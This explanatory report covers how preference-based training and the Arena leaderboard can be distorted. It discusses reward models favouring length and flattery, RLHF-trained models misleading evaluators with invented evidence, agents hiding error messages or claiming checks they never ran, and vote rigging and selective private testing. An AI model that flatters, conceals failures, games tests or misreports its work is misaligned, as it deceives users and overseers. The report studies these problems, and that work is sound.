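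The adjustment treats all length alike. If A's answers are longer because they include a step that B's leave out, the adjustment removes credit A deserves. It also covers only the features on the list. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emotional tone after noticing that recent models seemed more expressive. A rival leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

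Adjusting a ranking doesn't change what a model learned in training, and correcting for length during training has had limited success. In the 2024 experiments with DPO and similar methods, a length correction didn't remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

Rewriting an answer can show whether a feature causes a preference or merely accompanies it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes instructions for making an answer vague, so that it touches on many topics without explaining any. It also includes instructions for making the vague version concrete again at about the same length. If a reward model scores the vague version higher than the concrete one, length can't be the reason. A developer would have to repeat this for every suspected feature, and rewriting can accidentally change other features.

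### Confidence and agreement

Raters can also favour a confident answer or one that agrees with the user. In Tripathi and colleagues' experiment with LLM judges, the assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites were about equally effective at reversing a comparison. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that human raters choose agreeable answers over correct ones at significant rates. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites findings that some forms of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, become stronger after RLHF.

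Training can greatly amplify a slight bias in the comparisons. If agreeing with the user adds 0.5 to an answer's score, the agreeable answer beats an otherwise equal one 62% of the time. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148. A chatbot that originally agreed 10% of the time would agree 94% of the time after training.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can solve this, because the problem lies in the kind of information comparisons provide. That is right about collecting more of the same judgements, but too strong as a claim about all preference data. If raters looked up the facts before comparing a flattering mistake with a blunt correction, their choices could teach the model to prefer the correction.

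High satisfaction ratings are weak evidence that answers are honest. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with technically true statements).

### Training that made wrong answers convincing

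Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training could teach a model to fool people as well as reward models. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena comparisons and the other on human judgements of arguments for an answer. They rewarded programs for passing a problem's two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

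Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which:

| | Questions, Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs judged correct | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
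| Judgements that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The trained models supported wrong answers with more believable invented evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a student wrote. With one reward model, readers choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

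A later re-examination casts doubt on how much this shows about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models never saw the passages. Neither the model being trained nor the reward model could tell which answers were right, so sounding right was the main way to earn reward. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

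They repeated the training with the Arena reward, the newer Llama 3.1 and full passages for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gaming disappeared. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompting also mattered. They repeated only one of the three experiments, without the human judgements.

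The original study still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from the model after this training. But it is better evidence of what happens when a reward model can't check the facts than of what RLHF usually does. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

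An AI system that installs software or searches the web does much of its work where the rater can't see it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe mathematically what RLHF learns when the rater sees only part of what happened. The rater guesses the rest and prefers the run with the higher expected value, so the reward model learns how good each run looks to the rater instead of how good it is.

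Here is a version of their example with made-up numbers. An assistant tries to install some software and fails in both runs, but in run B it also hides the error message:

| | True value | What the rater sees | Value the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | −4 | An error message | −4 |
| Run B | −5 | No message | −1 |

When there is no message, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant never tried (worth 0) and a 20% chance that it hid a failure (worth −5), for an average of −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who saw everything would prefer A 73% of the time, but this rater prefers B 95% of the time. Hiding the error remains an advantage unless the rater thinks that more than 80% of silent runs conceal a failure.

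Making raters more suspicious can cause a different problem. If a successful installation normally leaves no message either, a suspicious rater will undervalue it, so the assistant may learn to produce a long log that proves it succeeded but wastes the rater's time. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", and they use "deceptive inflation" for gaining reward by making raters overestimate the results. They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, it must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that looks worse. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

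Even unlimited comparisons would only show more exactly how things look to the rater. If the developer also knew what the rater believed about the hidden events, they could sometimes work out the true values. But if two events look identical, the developer may learn only an average of their values from the choices. In four small simulations, accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the best policy three times and ordinary RLHF never did, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. With real raters, the developer would also have to find out what each one believed.

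Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions and reports that even leading models sometimes claim to have made checks they never performed. Training on comparisons may not be the cause, but a rater who reads only the final message can't tell whether such a claim is true.

### Asking for reasons

Asking raters why they chose a response can help when the reward model might learn the wrong reason for the choice. Hwang and colleagues turn a short reason, such as "it picks up the large box", into a direction in the reward model's feature space. They split each clip's features into the part along this direction and the rest, then train the model to predict the choice mainly from the first part.

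For example, suppose two numbers describe each box, the first for size and the second for redness. The large red box is (1, 1) and the small blue box is (0, 0). If a rater prefers the large red box, ordinary training on this pair raises the weights on both features. When training also uses the rater's reason, and that reason is size, represented by the direction (1, 0), only the difference in size counts, so the model learns nothing about colour.

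In simulated tests that swapped the colours after training, reward models that used reasons were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those trained by other methods. On new tasks, the resulting policies performed up to twice as well. The method relies on a language model to match each reason to the right features. This is probably harder for "this explanation is more insightful" than for "this box is larger".

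Asking raters for their reasons doesn't help when they have been fooled. Someone watching the robot hand could sincerely say they chose a clip because the robot grasped the object. A reward model trained on that reason would connect "grasped" with the image of a hand in front of an object.

### Time, tools and outcomes

A fooled rater needs better evidence, or perhaps just more time. Wen and colleagues gave readers three minutes for passages that would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so some of the readers' mistakes probably came from haste. The people who established the correct answers had no time limit. Giving every rater unlimited time would be expensive, and it wouldn't help raters judge events they can't see.

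Tools have a similar limit. The white lines helped people see whether the robot hand had reached the object, but they wouldn't show whether its grip was too weak. The students could run the programs they were judging. They spent slightly longer on those produced after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, yet made more mistakes in judging them. Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on their own model.

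Developers may be able to reward outcomes they can check instead of the rater's impression. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people much less often. But a check can miss failures it doesn't test for. Their programming model had learned from the two easiest tests, and in one case its program passed everything the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

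In many comparisons, nobody can check the outcome so directly. If the tenant follows the chatbot's advice and sends a firm letter, a developer could ask months later whether the deposit came back, but the answer wouldn't show whether a friendly phone call would have worked better.

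## Raters, voters and developers who distort the results

People can also distort comparisons on purpose. A rater may misreport a preference to influence how a chatbot behaves, and a voter may do the same to help a particular model top a leaderboard. A developer may test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Much of the evidence comes from Arena, the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, where a high position is worth money.

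### How Arena works and earns money

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Arena in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of them or calls a tie. Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each model, and reports the scores on an Elo-like scale. Arena chooses which models answer and shows the strongest ones more often. In 2024, *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, reported over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models.

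The project is now a company. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) reported more than 5 million users and 60 million conversations a month. The leaderboard is free, but since September 2025 the company has sold detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback to AI developers and other businesses. Annualised revenue passed $30 million in December 2025 and reached $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). This revenue depends on customers' usage and isn't recurring. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in its latest funding round, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

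Roof and Drew, who covered the January funding round, list OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among Arena's customers, and Arena ranks models from all four. This affects how far we can trust the ranking, though it doesn't show that Arena favours them. Developers can advertise a first place, so they have a reason to train their models to appeal to Arena's voters, and Arena sets the testing rules for companies that pay it.

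A new model needs days to collect enough votes, so Arena also publishes early scores from AutoEval, a reward model it trained on millions of past votes. Arena takes real prompts and other models' answers from recent comparisons and has the new model answer the same prompts. AutoEval scores both answers to each prompt and converts the difference between the scores into a probability, which counts as a fractional vote. Arena combines these votes with people's votes on the other models. The process takes under an hour, and Arena updates the score once enough people have voted.

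To test AutoEval, Arena trained a version on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The rank correlation between these scores and those from human votes was above 0.98. AutoEval identified the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was more than 15 points. This accuracy is impressive because models 10 points apart are almost evenly matched, although Arena ran the test itself.

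Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool. A developer who did this would keep the highest-scoring of many candidates, and this kind of selection eventually made responses worse in the overoptimisation experiments described earlier. Arena's test probably doesn't cover this case, because developers had presumably not chosen the test models for their AutoEval scores. AutoEval also learns from Arena's votes, including any dishonest ones that Arena fails to remove.

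### Why a rater might misreport a preference

Paid raters often have no stake in how a chatbot will behave, but those who do may get a result they prefer by lying. In the earlier example where 60 raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, the fitted scores put B first, with an average win rate of 70% to A's 60%. Now suppose 21 of the 60 claim to prefer C to B. B then beats C in 79% of comparisons instead of 100%, so its average win rate falls to 59.5%. A still has 60% and moves into first place, so the 21 raters get their favourite response by lying about the other two.

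A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that two existing methods for raters with different preferences aren't strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care about a feature of the responses that matters to nobody. Even a rater who only chooses between responses, and so can't exaggerate a score, can do this by always picking the response with that feature.

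Developers can remove the incentive to lie, but the result may be much worse for raters overall. A developer could always follow the same rater, who would then have no reason to lie, but nobody else would have any influence. The developer could instead allow only two possible outcomes, fixed in advance, so that raters can't gain by misreporting which they prefer. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, to show that without further assumptions every strategyproof method must work in one of these two ways. Either can ignore what most raters want, so with k raters the worst-case result is no better than 1/k of the highest average benefit that any policy could achieve. For ten raters that limit is 10%, and collecting more comparisons doesn't raise it.

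They get around this limit by assuming that a policy can adjust each feature of its responses separately, for instance making them more formal without making them longer. Their method estimates how much each rater cares about each feature, then takes the median for each feature. Suppose three raters' choices imply weights of 1, 2 and 6 on formality. The average is 3 and the median is 2. If the third rater exaggerates enough to raise their implied weight to 15, the average rises to 6 but the median stays at 2.

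The method also allows for errors in these estimates by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible weights. This leaves raters a small incentive to lie. The limit on what a rater could gain by lying halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons. To get close to the best policy, a developer needs many raters and many comparisons from each. The developer also has to know which rater made each choice and, in advance, which features matter. These are mathematical results, so they don't show how often real raters lie.

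### How many dishonest votes it takes

Anyone can vote on Arena, including people who want a particular model to win. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, estimated how much such people could change the rankings. To avoid affecting the live leaderboard, they added simulated votes to about 1.7 million real past votes on 129 models. Hundreds of dishonest votes were enough to improve a model's rank, and even 1,000 would be less than 0.06% of the total. So few votes can matter because neighbouring models often have almost the same score.

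Arena doesn't tell voters which models they are comparing, which should make it hard to favour one, but other researchers have found that a model can often be recognised from its answers. Arena also looks for bots and unusual voting patterns, and it discards votes when an answer reveals the model's name. Min and colleagues warned Arena about the problem in September 2024. They tested several defences and concluded that stronger protection was still needed. Their simulations don't show whether anyone has rigged the real leaderboard, or whether Arena's staff would have noticed.

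### How testing many versions raises a score

A developer can also get an inflated score from honest votes. Suppose a company privately tests 27 equally good versions of a chatbot. Their scores will still differ by chance, because each version gets different prompts and voters. With 3,000 votes on each version, mostly against evenly matched opponents, the standard error, or typical size of these chance differences, is about 6 Elo points. If the differences follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true level. A company that publishes only that score will therefore overstate the chatbot's rating by about 13 points on average.

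Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Arena let developers withhold the scores of versions they decided not to release. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing in fewer comparisons than its commercial rivals.

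The two sides disagree about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation's result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the gain depended on how much the simulated versions differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of only about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that this estimate came from a simulation that started from real Arena data and measured only the effect of chance. The estimate is close to what the simple calculation above would give.

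A gain due to chance shrinks as new votes come in. Arena said that if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. This helps, but if the developer chose the winner after 2,000 votes and Arena pools the old votes with the new, half of the gain remains when Arena removes the label. Arena could remove all of the gain by using only the new votes.

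But voters really do prefer some versions to others, and the gain from choosing one of those doesn't shrink. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if voters prefer the more useful answers. If they also reward something else, such as a chatty tone, a developer who tests 27 versions is more likely to find one that has it than a developer who tests only one.

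Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that this difference was within the expected noise because each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. That is true, but it also means that models several places apart on the leaderboard may be equally good. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is less likely to be due to chance, so a developer who could test both versions would have had an advantage over one who had to guess which was better.

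### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives developers data, because they can record the prompts that Arena sends to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models had together received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of its comparisons. The 8.9% excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download but which are not fully open source. Singh and colleagues counted these separately, at 29.7%, so their total for both groups is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

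The effect of this data on human votes is less clear. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard uses Arena-style prompts, but, as Arena pointed out, a language model judges the answers. The model improved little on other tasks, which suggests it mainly learned to handle prompts like Arena's.

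Arena denies giving large companies special treatment. It says any developer can test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspect only some developers knew how much testing was possible. Even if every developer knows the rules, companies with the most versions to test have an advantage.

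### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version to the public. The leaderboard's operators then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, and The Decoder (2025) reported that its answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. AiNews reports that the released version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

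Meta had labelled its entry experimental, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had optimised the model for human preference, and they updated their policies. Nobody has shown that any votes were dishonest. Visitors seem to have preferred the experimental version, but the ranking misled anyone who expected the public version to perform as well.

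### Two votes out of 57,477

Sometimes first place depends on a handful of votes even when nobody has tried to influence the result. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again to confirm the change. Removing two votes from a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 human votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. Both votes were losses by one of these versions to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

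They repeated the test on the ranks that Arena calculates from each score's 95% confidence interval instead of the score alone. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. If three models score 1,500, 1,494 and 1,485, each with a margin of 6 points, the first two share first place and the third ranks second. The last column below shows how many removals were enough to change which models ranked first by this method.

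| Dataset | Votes | Removals that changed the highest scorer | Removals that changed first place by ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
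| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

Two votes can decide first place only when the leaders are almost exactly tied. Suppose a leading model has 5,000 comparisons and we remove two losses to models that it normally beats 95% of the time. Its score rises by about 0.3 Elo points. A 0.3-point lead corresponds to a 50.04% win rate, and the score's standard error is about 5 points. If two votes are enough to reverse the order, there was not enough evidence to tell which model was better.

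This isn't evidence of fraud. Huang and colleagues searched all the votes after they were cast for the ones that mattered most, which a dishonest voter could not do in advance. When they removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In the other datasets, the leader stayed first every time. Upsets also have innocent explanations, since a model that wins 95% of its comparisons still loses one in 20. Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention. Even accurate results can produce a fragile ranking, as removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team.

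MT-bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because it uses experts and 80 carefully designed questions. But it also had only six models, and its top two may have been further apart in quality. The researchers found that rankings are more stable when the gaps between scores are larger. A comparison of experts and ordinary voters on the same models and prompts would be needed to test whether experts make a ranking more stable.

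### What each defence can do

Identity checks make it harder to cast many dishonest votes. If each verified person can vote ten times a day, 500 votes require 50 people for a day or one person for 50 days. The checks don't stop verified people from lying, and they would probably discourage some honest visitors. They also have no effect on a developer who publishes only the best of many results.

Outlier detection means looking for votes or voters that differ from the rest. Removing individual surprising votes is risky because some upsets are expected. If a strong model has won 190 of 200 comparisons with a weak one, removing its ten losses would make it look unbeatable. Checking a voter's whole record is safer. If two models are evenly matched, an honest voter with no favourite has only about a one-in-a-million chance of picking a particular one 20 times in a row. But someone who sincerely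 prefers that model's style could easily do it, so the record can help identify unusual voters but not their motives. Someone who lies only occasionally is harder to detect.

Publishing the scores of all tested versions would address selection. If a developer's 27 scores varied no more than chance would predict, readers could see that the average was a better estimate than the highest score. Singh and colleagues recommend this, along with a limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. If the versions were equally good, testing three instead of 27 would reduce the expected inflation of the highest score from 2 standard errors to about 0.85, provided the developer didn't keep testing new batches. However, Arena's policy has been to publish results only for publicly available models, and publishing every score might make developers reluctant to test unfinished ones. Neither measure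 would stop a developer from training a model to please Arena's voters, which Arena tries to counter in part by adjusting scores for style.

Expert raters are easier to identify and can take more time over each comparison, but they cost more. There are also fewer of them, so each dishonest expert has more influence. Their preferences may also differ from those of the people who will use the model. If they always judge the same questions, as on MT-bench, developers can prepare for those questions.

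Reporting ranges instead of exact ranks is the best defence against reading too much into near-ties. It also makes a small amount of cheating less worthwhile, because gaining 3 points rarely changes which models share first place. But in Search Arena, as the table shows, changing first place took fewer removals with ranges than with single scores, because a model whose range barely overlaps the leader's can enter or leave the top group after a tiny change. Ranges also measure only chance error. If 500 people vote dishonestly for a model, its whole range moves up, and the extra votes narrow it slightly.
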